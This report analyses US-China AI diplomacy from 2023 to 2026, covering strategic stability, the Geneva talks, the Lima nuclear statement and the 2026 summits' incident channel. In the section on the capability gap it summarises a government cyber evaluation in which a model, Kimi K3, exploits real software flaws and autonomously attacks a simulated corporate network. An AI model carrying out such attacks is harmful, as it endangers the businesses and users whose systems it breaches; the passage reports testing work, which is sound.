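# Can US-China dialogue produce AI safety arrangements while the two countries compete?

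## What is at issue, and what do the main terms mean?

The United States and China are the world's two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments want to come first. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes Donald Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins" and a Chinese five-year plan that calls for seizing the "commanding heights" of science and technology. Yet according to the US, the two governments agreed during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026 to open a direct line for AI incidents and to hold talks on the technology's risks and benefits. Nobody yet knows what these commitments will achieve, how long they will last, or whether the two sides could keep and verify stronger ones.

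The hedge "by the US account" is needed because much of the evidence comes from readouts, which are a government's own published accounts of a meeting and which the other side may not have approved. In its September readout, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for "SI incidents". (Super intelligence is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, not only for machines that surpass people.) The wording is softer in the passage that Lonergan quotes from the Chinese readout, where the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and AI must stay under human control. No signed text settles the difference, because the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis*. It is safer to treat a commitment that appears in only one readout as that government's claim.

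### Two meanings of strategic stability

Strategic stability is a term from nuclear theory. *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations* (Rust, 2026), a commentary for the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes it as a stasis between two nuclear-armed states in which neither has a reason to strike first, because each knows that either could still retaliate with devastating effect if attacked.

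Crisis stability means that neither side gains by shooting first, even during a confrontation. China, for example, has a smaller arsenal than the United States and keeps its launcher locations secret. Chinese leaders can wait out an ambiguous radar warning if they trust that enough missiles would survive an American attack, but they have a reason to launch early if they expect to lose the whole force.

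Arms-race stability means that neither side gains by building more weapons. Missile defence can undermine it, because when one side builds interceptors for protection, the other has a reason to build more missiles. Rust attributes much of the recent growth in China's arsenal to worry about US advances in missile defence and conventional weapons. Golden Dome, the American plan for a shield against Russian and Chinese missiles as well as smaller threats, has added to that worry.

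This older meaning covers AI fairly easily. In the essays collected in *Enhancing US-China Strategic Stability in an Era of Strategic Competition* (Kim 2021), twelve American and Chinese security experts already treated AI as a stability problem, alongside missile defence, space and cyber operations. Lonergan describes how AI could cause such a problem. A military might use AI to sift intelligence for signs of attack, and the system might produce a distorted or invented picture. A human would still decide whether to launch, but on false information and under time pressure. This is a problem of crisis stability even though no machine controls a weapon.

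"Constructive strategic stability" is a much wider idea than the traditional "strategic stability". Xi proposed the phrase to Trump in Beijing on 14 May 2026 and Trump endorsed it, according to CISS's *Da Wei Publishes Article in Contemporary International Relations* (2026), a notice from a security studies centre at Tsinghua University. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, defines it in four parts, none of which mentions missiles: cooperation as the mainstay, competition within proper limits, manageable differences, and a peace that both sides can expect. China Policy summarises a Chinese explanation that the traditional term sounded negative because it was about preventing war, pre-emptive strikes and arms races. The explanation says the new term needs positive content, with suggestions ranging from trade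 and public health to tourism. Chinese scholars cited in Tracking People's Daily's *The Deal Beijing Offered Trump* want it to cover technology, supply chains and even the way each country assesses the other.

The phrase does carry some meaning, because accepting competition within limits is a real change in China's position. Rust notes that Chinese leaders had spent a decade rejecting competition as a description of the relationship, and that Xi told the US secretary of state in 2023 that great-power competition was out of step with the times. But the two governments have not said where the limits are, and they gave the phrase different meanings from the start. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, compares their accounts of the May summit and describes "a mutually useful ambiguity". The White House tied the phrase to "fairness and reciprocity" and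 presented it alongside aircraft orders, farm purchases and new boards for trade and investment. Its fact sheet did not mention Taiwan. Xi called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries, and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, tied stability to respect for China's "core interests".

The phrase is useful because it can cover almost any cooperative project. People's Daily's *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* presented AI talks as a concrete step in carrying out what the two leaders had agreed, so the talks needed no separate political justification in Beijing. The wording is also flexible. By the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November, Xi was describing the relationship as one of "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). This version adopts the two American qualifiers,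 "fairness" and "reciprocity", and puts a Chinese one, "respect", before them.

The drawback of defining stability as "competition within proper limits" is that nobody can say what would count as a breach. Analysts can argue about crisis stability with numbers, such as how many missiles would survive and how many interceptors could stop them, but this definition gives them nothing similar to measure. After the Shenzhen meeting, Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told the state-run Global Times (2026) that Taiwan bears directly on strategic stability, and another Chinese scholar listed new US restrictions on remote access to chips among the frictions that Washington had to address. On that reading, a dispute over almost anything can count against stability, and the AI talks are part of the same framework.

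Friendly language from Beijing did not protect Japan once Taiwan came up. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Redefines Stability as Non-Interference* (2026), a critical reading of Chinese usage, reports that Xi told Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae in October 2025 that he sought a "constructive and stable" relationship. A week later Beijing reacted angrily to her remarks in parliament about Taiwan, and by January it had tightened export controls on dual-use goods. The case is a warning for the United States, though the parallel is loose because its relationship with China differs from Japan's.

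### Five kinds of arrangement

To judge how strong a particular promise is, it is more useful to ask what a government has to do or give up, and whether the other side could tell if it cheated, than to rely on either meaning of stability. On that basis, arrangements between rivals fall into five kinds, from weakest to strongest. Most of the examples below come from Lonergan's account.

| Arrangement | What each government takes on | Example |
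|---|---|---|
| Shared statement of principle | A common form of words, with no duty to act | Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Regular dialogue | A duty to keep meeting | The AI dialogue of 2026, Washington's "Super Intelligence Dialogue" |
| Notification channel | A duty to tell the other side about certain events | The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, on which Washington and Moscow agreed in 1987 |
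| Agreed rules of conduct | A duty to behave, or not behave, in specified ways | The US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which aimed to prevent crises between the two navies |
| Verified limit | A ceiling, with means for the other side to check it | New START, which capped deployed US and Russian nuclear warheads and launchers until it expired in February 2026 |

The September promises belong to the first three rows. Lonergan observes that they contain no means of enforcement or verification, and they would not slow AI development in either country. She classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and lower the risk of an accidental clash without limiting what either may own. She also counts the Incidents at Sea Agreement as one. New START is an arms control agreement, a category distinguished by verification.

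Confidence-building measures are easy to drop. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European transparency agreement that set no penalty for doing so. Negotiating such measures can also become an end in itself. But arrangements low on the scale can still be useful. The United States used its hotline to Moscow, set up in 1963, during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, when there was no time to negotiate a treaty. And if a government stops sending its usual notifications, other governments can take that as a warning.

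Governments also do not necessarily move up the scale once they have started. The 1963 hotline eventually led to the risk reduction centres, but that took 24 years, and the centres began to handle cyber crises only in 2013. All of these steps stayed within one category, communication channels.

Unofficial dialogue falls outside the scale because it binds no government. Diplomats call formal talks between governments Track 1 and purely non-governmental exchanges Track 2. Track 1.5 mixes officials with scholars and business figures. Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026) describes a meeting of about 40 people on 25 August, a month before the Washington summit. Its theme was "Constructive Strategic Stability", and AI was among its subjects. The workshops behind Kim's 2021 collection are an earlier example of unofficial dialogue. Participants in such meetings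 can test an idea before any official has to take responsibility for it.

### How far apart the two countries are in AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and alter it. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the strongest American ones are closed, meaning that users can reach them only through the company's own service.

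Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Researchers measure training compute by the number of arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. It estimates a fifth as many for Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. Yet Kimi K2 Thinking scores far higher on Epoch's general index of capability, 145 against GPT-4's 126. Compute matters a great deal, but it is a poor guide to the relative ability of models from different years.

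Some estimates put Chinese AI models months behind American ones, while others find almost no gap. On Epoch's index, which runs to the end of 2025, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tests models for the US government, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with an American lead of 2.7% in March. In the autumn Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 3%, which Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* traces to scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on a single benchmark, LiveBench.

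These numbers conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. The results depend heavily on whether developers can see the test questions in advance. V4 Pro looked only about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, while CAISI included non-public tests and found a gap of eight months. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI might have a political agenda and pointed to an independent index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, on which the gap had held steady. That was a fair objection in May. But in October, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that questions that were private or had hidden answers carried 60% of the weight. ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) reported that the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader then grew from 3 points to 12. This makes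 CAISI's figure look more credible than the near-parity ones, although secrecy does not explain the whole jump, because the new index also gave more weight to practical, multi-step tasks.

Which skill is tested matters as much. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models in one set of front-end coding tests, and Axios based *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) on that result. A week after the model's release, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test of its hacking skills. The test included 41 tasks built around real software flaws, in which the most serious outcome was running code of the model's own choice on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the best models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

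Some widely quoted figures measure how far open-weight models lag, rather than comparing the two countries. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by four months since January 2026, a gap that reflects publishing policy as much as Chinese capability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cyber tasks, but Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* repeats the number as a gap in general intelligence.

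The best-supported estimate is that Chinese models trail American ones by seven or eight months in general ability. That may already be too low, because the gap on the Artificial Analysis index was wider in late November than in October, with the top American model scoring 65 and the top Chinese model 47.

For an incident channel, though, the ranking matters less than what the trailing model can already do. The British and American testers also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated corporate network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed 17 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best US models, but it finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack. The testers still concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own once given access and told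 to do so. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights within days.

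## What came of the first official AI talks, from 2023 to 2025?

Before 2026, American and Chinese officials held only one round of talks devoted to AI, in May 2024. Six months later, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a single sentence about nuclear weapons. The Trump administration did not pursue the matter after taking office in January 2025.

### Woodside, November 2023

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to the talks at a summit in Woodside, south of San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. Relations were so poor that the two militaries had suspended their regular dialogue for more than a year, and the presidents agreed to restart that too. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI, in which both leaders affirmed that government talks should address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree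 to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) was about as brief. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the result "modest", noted that nobody had explained the form or substance of the talks, and found the Chinese statement vaguer than the American one.

The South China Morning Post's *Joe Biden, Xi Jinping, in first meeting in a year* mentioned an anticipated agreement to restrict AI in autonomous weapons, but the White House readout contains no such agreement.

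Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later described the Chinese leaders' attitude in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a Los Angeles Times article. He believed that Xi and Wang Yi, the foreign minister, sincerely wanted some form of cooperation on AI, but that they felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected the process to take a long time.

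### Geneva, May 2024

On 14 May 2024, about nine officials from each government met for seven hours in a Geneva hotel (The Japan Times, 2024). Two technology officials led the American side. Tarun Chhabra was senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, and Seth Center was the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, who headed the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. His job was relations with the United States rather than technology or arms control.

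The United States had limited aims for the Geneva talks. American officials told reporters beforehand that they wanted to exchange views on technical risks and were not seeking a joint statement, according to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss ‘AI Risk’* (2024). They ruled out joint research on frontier models and said that US technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation". This excluded export controls on advanced chips, the subject that China most wanted to raise.

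Afterwards each government published its own account. In *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks*, Watson (2024) said that the United States had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China), but she gave no examples. An unnamed official had been slightly more specific before the meeting, complaining that China's rapid use of AI in civilian, military and security work often undermined the security of the United States and its allies (CNBC Africa, *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*).

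China complained about American "restrictions and repression" in AI, according to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). China also wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI worldwide. A Carnegie researcher quoted by Semafor thought Beijing hoped to strengthen its reputation as a responsible power.

The two accounts have little in common. In the Chinese account, both sides recognised that AI brings opportunities and risks, while in the American one, Washington affirmed the need to keep lines of communication open. Geopolitechs, a newsletter that translated the Chinese foreign ministry's version, described very limited consensus and no material outcome.

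The meeting seems to have gone worse than the polite wording suggests. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Ryan Hass, a former US official now at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called the meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He blamed poor preparation, saying the two delegations arrived with different expectations about the agenda and what they would achieve. These are mostly American impressions, and Chinese participants might describe the meeting differently.

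Analysts disagree about whether Washington sent the right people. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) describes American technical experts facing Chinese foreign policy officials who wanted the export controls lifted. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) gives a similar account. But the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the Geneva talks badly lacked technical expertise because generalists from the diplomatic and security staffs ran them.

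The lists of participants suggest that both descriptions are partly right. Chhabra and Center specialised in technology policy but did not run the bodies that test AI models. A foreign ministry diplomat responsible for American affairs led the Chinese delegation, which also included officials from the science ministry, the industry ministry, the internet regulator and the state planning agency. An earlier Geopolitechs commentary inferred from this choice of leader that Beijing saw the dialogue, much like the climate talks, mainly as part of US-China relations, with AI safety secondary.

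Neither list includes a defence ministry, and the published accounts are about risk, safety and governance. This is hard to reconcile with MacCarthy and Schonander's claim that the meeting focused on military uses of AI.

### Why there was no second round

In late August 2024, Sullivan met Wang Yi outside Beijing. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said they agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time", but that round never took place.

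The change of US administration partly explains why the talks collapsed. Sullivan says he urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue but found them "far more laissez-faire" and not particularly interested. Center's position at the State Department also disappeared. Asia Society attributes the collapse mainly to the fact that no institution behind the talks had both technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them. This is plausible, since a channel that depends on a few political appointees will probably end when they leave.

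But Biden still had almost five months in office after the August meeting, so the handover cannot be the only reason. The two sides' agendas probably also gave them little reason to resume talks quickly. Washington would not discuss export controls, and Sullivan thought Beijing naturally saw any American initiative to limit a capability as a trap.

A Council on Foreign Relations commentary offers a harsher explanation, arguing that Beijing uses AI dialogues to seek access to American technology and is largely unwilling to make or keep serious safety commitments. China's behaviour in Geneva fits that view. Singer notes that in 2024 the United States rejected "chips for safety", in which it would ease chip controls in return for Chinese safety measures. Yet in Lima, six months after Geneva, China agreed to the nuclear statement without getting any relief, even though Xi objected to the export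 controls and Biden defended them. That counts against the strongest version of the sceptics' case, though China gave up very little by agreeing to the statement.

### The Lima statement, November 2024

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Trump won the US election. They agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point. According to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024), China had never made such a statement before.

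Sullivan (2026) writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the agreement on human control of nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate. If he is right, negotiations began around the time of the Woodside summit or earlier, and the Geneva meeting was at most one stage in them. Before Geneva, the State Department was already pressing China and Russia to match American declarations that only humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

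The promise took a year to secure, a long time for something almost anyone would accept. Sullivan says this was because Chinese officials are sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk, and because Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so an agreement with Washington would expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow. A few months earlier, China had also refused to sign a document from a conference in Seoul that rejected the use of AI in nuclear launches. A reporter raised this refusal at the Lima briefing (Sullivan, 2024, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*), but Sullivan would not speculate about why Beijing had changed its position.

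The commitment is narrow. It does not define "human control" or the point at which a decision begins, so it does not rule out the case Lonergan describes, in which a human orders a launch based on false information from an AI system. It also has no means of verification, and neither government has to report anything to the other or show how its nuclear command works.

The leaders' agreement does not cover conventional weapons. They added only that both countries should consider the risks of military AI carefully and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner", which does not rule out any weapon or any use of one. A separate and harder question is what human control would require of the two militaries in practice.

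The commitment's actual wording covers one decision, but later descriptions often make it sound broader. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which would also cover warning and communications systems. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes it as a promise not to give AI control of nuclear weapons systems.

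MacCarthy and Schonander doubt that the statement was a formal agreement. They think each government had its own reasons to keep humans in charge and would have done so whatever the other did, so the diplomats only had to negotiate when and where to announce it. Sullivan conceded part of this in Lima, telling reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons. He defended the statement as a basic principle to build on, and later as proof that the two countries could manage risks while competing.

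That is fair, but the statement showed only that the two governments could jointly renounce something neither was about to do, not that either would give up something it wanted. It also had no protection against a change of president. Sullivan replied "No, obviously not" when a reporter asked whether he had assurances that Trump would carry it out.

### Did work outside the official talks prepare the wording?

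The two governments found it easier to cooperate at the United Nations, where neither had to make a promise to the other. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on AI for sustainable development by consensus. A US official told reporters that Washington had "negotiated very hard" with China over the text. In July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution. But the resolutions were not binding and dealt with civilian AI, so they were not a direct step toward a nuclear commitment.

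Unofficial meetings discussed the risks in more depth. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023, brought together prominent scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval and helping people to build weapons of mass destruction. Two months later in Geneva, Chinese officials reportedly found these kinds of danger academic, so Chinese scientists could evidently endorse a concern well before their government was ready to negotiate about it.

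Other groups included people with closer ties to government. In the same week as the Geneva talks, American and Chinese experts held what DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) called a deeper exchange. In August, former Chinese ambassador to Washington Cui Tiankai and former US treasury secretary Larry Summers joined another set of talks by video, according to CPIFA's *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2024).

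The dialogue most likely to have influenced Lima is the one on AI and national security between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing. It covered a relevant subject and began well before the Lima negotiations, having run for seven years by mid-2026. Brookings (2026) says the dialogue explored emerging issues before the governments had fully developed their positions.

Still, the evidence that the Brookings-Tsinghua meetings produced the wording of the Lima statement is weak. The American government already had the formula in its own declarations and did not need scholars to supply it. China refused to sign the Seoul document after about five years of these meetings, so something else probably changed its mind that autumn. Sullivan describes the Lima statement as the result of negotiation between governments. He calls unofficial talks valuable, but no substitute for official ones.

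The participants make a more careful claim. David Edelman, an American member of the Brookings-Tsinghua group, told Hass that experts can explore where policies might overlap while their governments keep "total deniability". Governments can then adopt or reject the ideas. This deniability is useful, but it makes the meetings' influence very hard to trace. The meetings may well have made the idea of human control familiar to Chinese experts who advise their government, but there is no good evidence that they did more.

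### 2025

In July 2025 both governments published AI action plans, three days apart. The American plan, *Winning the Race*, called for stronger export controls and for countering Chinese influence in international bodies that set rules for AI. It also encouraged American companies to release open models, citing their "geostrategic value". China's plan called for global cooperation centred on the United Nations, and Beijing proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. Neither plan revived the Geneva talks.

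The American and Chinese plans overlapped somewhat on risk. The American plan assigned CAISI, the government's model-testing centre, to evaluate frontier models for dangers to national security, and the Chinese plan also called for testing and risk assessment. But the two governments pursued these aims separately, and Washington treated international AI rules as another area of competition.

By autumn 2025, trade had become the more pressing problem. China announced broad export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used to make chips and other components of AI systems. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed a truce under which China suspended the new controls.

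AI was a minor subject at the meeting. According to the Chinese account, Xi named AI, telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious disease among the areas with good prospects for cooperation. The White House fact sheet on the deal did not mention AI cooperation. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed chips, but not Blackwell, the most advanced line from the American chip designer Nvidia. The leaders announced no AI dialogue and did not publicly extend the Lima commitment.

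In January 2026 Sullivan was still urging the two governments to start sustained, senior-level talks. The Trump administration began to support the idea only that spring, after the American company Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model whose ability to find and exploit software flaws alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing.

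## What did the three summits of 2026 commit the two governments to?

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May, in Washington in late September and in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. No signed text on AI has emerged from any of the meetings. The promises come from government statements, press briefings and television interviews, and several appear in only one government's account. The table compares the two accounts and places each promise on the scale introduced earlier, which runs from a statement of principle to a verified limit.

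| Summit | Promise | American account | Chinese account | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks between the governments on AI | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described them during the summit | The foreign ministry confirmed them on 19 May | Dialogue |
| Beijing, May | A "protocol" to keep powerful models from non-state actors | Bessent alone | Absent from the 19 May statement | None yet; a rule of conduct if negotiated |
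| Washington, September | AI dialogue | "Established", with the next exchange by November | Agreed to establish, with the next exchange in November | Dialogue |
| Washington, September | AI incident channel | Agreed to establish | Agreed to establish | Notification channel, once it opens |
| Washington, September | Memorandum on crisis communication between the militaries | Agreed to speed up work on crisis communication | Agreed to sign a memorandum | Notification channel, once signed |
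| Washington, September | Calling AI "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed | Beijing "respects" the American wording | Off the scale |
| Shenzhen, November | AI to remain under human control | No matching general statement known | Xi said both countries should ensure it | Statement of principle |
| Shenzhen, November | An "action plan" for constructive strategic stability | No known mention | Agreed to draw one up | Dialogue |
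| Shenzhen, November | "Joint guardrails" on AI | Trump, at a press briefing | No known mention | None yet; rules of conduct if negotiated |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent, on television | No known mention | Statement of principle |

### Beijing, May

A week before Trump flew to Beijing, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official AI talks led by Bessent, according to Fudan University's preview of the summit. During the summit, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He also spoke of a "protocol" for keeping these models away from non-state actors, including criminal and terrorist groups.

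Mythos seems to have been the immediate worry. The Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to patch vulnerabilities, and Bessent expected Google and OpenAI to make similar leaps in capability. He presented the talks as a way for the United States to put in its own best practices and values "and then roll those out to the world". He doubted there would be any discussions if China were leading.

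Beijing confirmed the talks but not the protocol. On 19 May, four days after Trump's visit ended, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told a reporter that the two leaders had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to a dialogue between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, took this as confirmation of what Bessent had said. But Guo described two leading AI powers working together on development and governance for the good of the international community. He did not mention non-state actors or suggest that China would adopt American practices.

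China had good reason to avoid the subject. Many of its best models are open-weight, so criminals can run them too. A serious protocol would have to stop companies such as Moonshot from publishing the weights of sufficiently dangerous models. This rule of conduct would restrict Chinese companies more than American ones, which mostly keep their strongest models closed anyway. The two governments' only firm commitment at the Beijing summit was to hold talks. Neither is known to have published such a protocol, and the passages on AI that both issued in September do not mention one.

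Two months later, on 21 July, Reuters was still reporting the talks as a plan. Asia Times (2026) expected the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property to top the agenda when Xi came to Washington. By then, commentators in China were saying that Washington wanted talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai that month. Bessent, by contrast, had told Americans that China was talking because it was behind.

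### Washington, September

The incident channel came out of trade negotiations. On 20 September, three days before Xi's state visit began, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American side proposed an alert system at those talks for AI incidents that amount to national security threats. The official Chinese report, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026), is almost entirely about economics, with one sentence on AI at the end.

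The White House announced the channel five days later, late on Friday 25 September. The two governments probably agreed to it so quickly because the text settles so little. The text no longer refers to national security threats. The White House promised only a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, added that nobody had explained what kind of notification each side would give the other.

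Beijing published its version on Saturday. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the US and Chinese texts, which are nearly identical. Both describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral" channel for "incidents". The close match suggests that negotiators had agreed the wording in advance. The softer Chinese wording that Lonergan quotes is therefore not Beijing's only version. The dialogue and the channel are the best-documented AI promises of the year, because each government included both in its own text.

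The two governments' accounts still differ in three ways. The White House said that the two countries had "established" the dialogue, while Beijing said that they had agreed to establish it. The American account put the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese account "in November 2026". These two differences are small, but the third, over the name, drew more attention.

According to the White House, both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. The Chinese text, however, calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the foreign ministry's response when asked about this, which was that China "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording". The reply politely avoids confirming or denying Trump's claim. In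 November, Xinhua's English report of the Shenzhen meeting still used "artificial intelligence" in its account of Xi's remarks.

The name has no practical effect on either country's AI policy, but it gives outsiders a rare chance to compare an American claim about what Xi accepted with what Chinese officials then did.

China's foreign ministry said that the two sides had also agreed at the summit to sign a memorandum of understanding on strengthening crisis communication and preventing crises between their armed forces, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The report describes the Chinese statement as one page long and light on details. A memorandum of understanding usually records governments' intentions without legally binding them, and the two sides had only agreed to sign one. The memorandum is not specifically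 about AI, but it could still matter for AI because a faulty military system might cause an encounter that the two armed forces would need to explain to each other.

Analysts disagreed about how much to read into these commitments. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management looked like an effort to make stability more durable and less dependent on the two leaders. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. Both could be right, since Wang was describing the purpose of the commitments and McGuire was describing how much further the two governments could go.

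American officials set low expectations. Before the summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", adding that this was China's position too. At the White House on 24 September, Xi instead spoke of a responsibility to manage AI for good and keep its development under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

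Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, then wrote that the United States was committed to diplomacy on AI, but that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Washington had also asked the G20, the group of large economies, to stay out of governing AI. China has wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for AI rules since at least the Geneva talks of 2024, so the two governments agreed to a dialogue while disagreeing about what it should lead to.

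### Shenzhen, November

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue before the third summit, in a speech on 10 November to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the talks were meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He confirmed that the two governments had agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

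He also made a new point, that the United States expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes these passages and his warning that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

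An exchange of testing methods would be more useful than a general conversation about risk. If American evaluators explained how they check whether a model can break into a computer network, Chinese evaluators could run a similar test, and each side could more easily interpret the other's warnings. But a rival would also learn something about what American models can do and which dangers Washington takes most seriously. Bessent spoke only of an expectation, and neither the Chinese account of Shenzhen nor the reported remarks of Trump and Bessent afterwards shows that such an exchange took place.

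The Chinese account covers AI only briefly. According to Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that the technology always remains under human control. Xinhua does not say that Trump agreed, and its report does not mention the AI dialogue or the incident channel.

Xinhua does record one agreement, to "map out an action plan" for building a constructive relationship of strategic stability. The plan covers the whole relationship, and Xi also raised trade, narcotics, the return of illegal immigrants, online fraud and Taiwan that day, so AI may get a chapter or only a sentence. The two leaders agreed to write a plan but did not agree on its contents, so the agreement counts as dialogue on the scale. It could rank higher if the finished plan gives officials tasks and dates.

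Trump went further, telling Fox News on 19 November that both leaders wanted regulations. At a White House briefing the next day, he said of super intelligence that "it may be too super" and that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report from the American broadcaster NPR, called this a new move from a president who had argued that regulation would help China. It noted that nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

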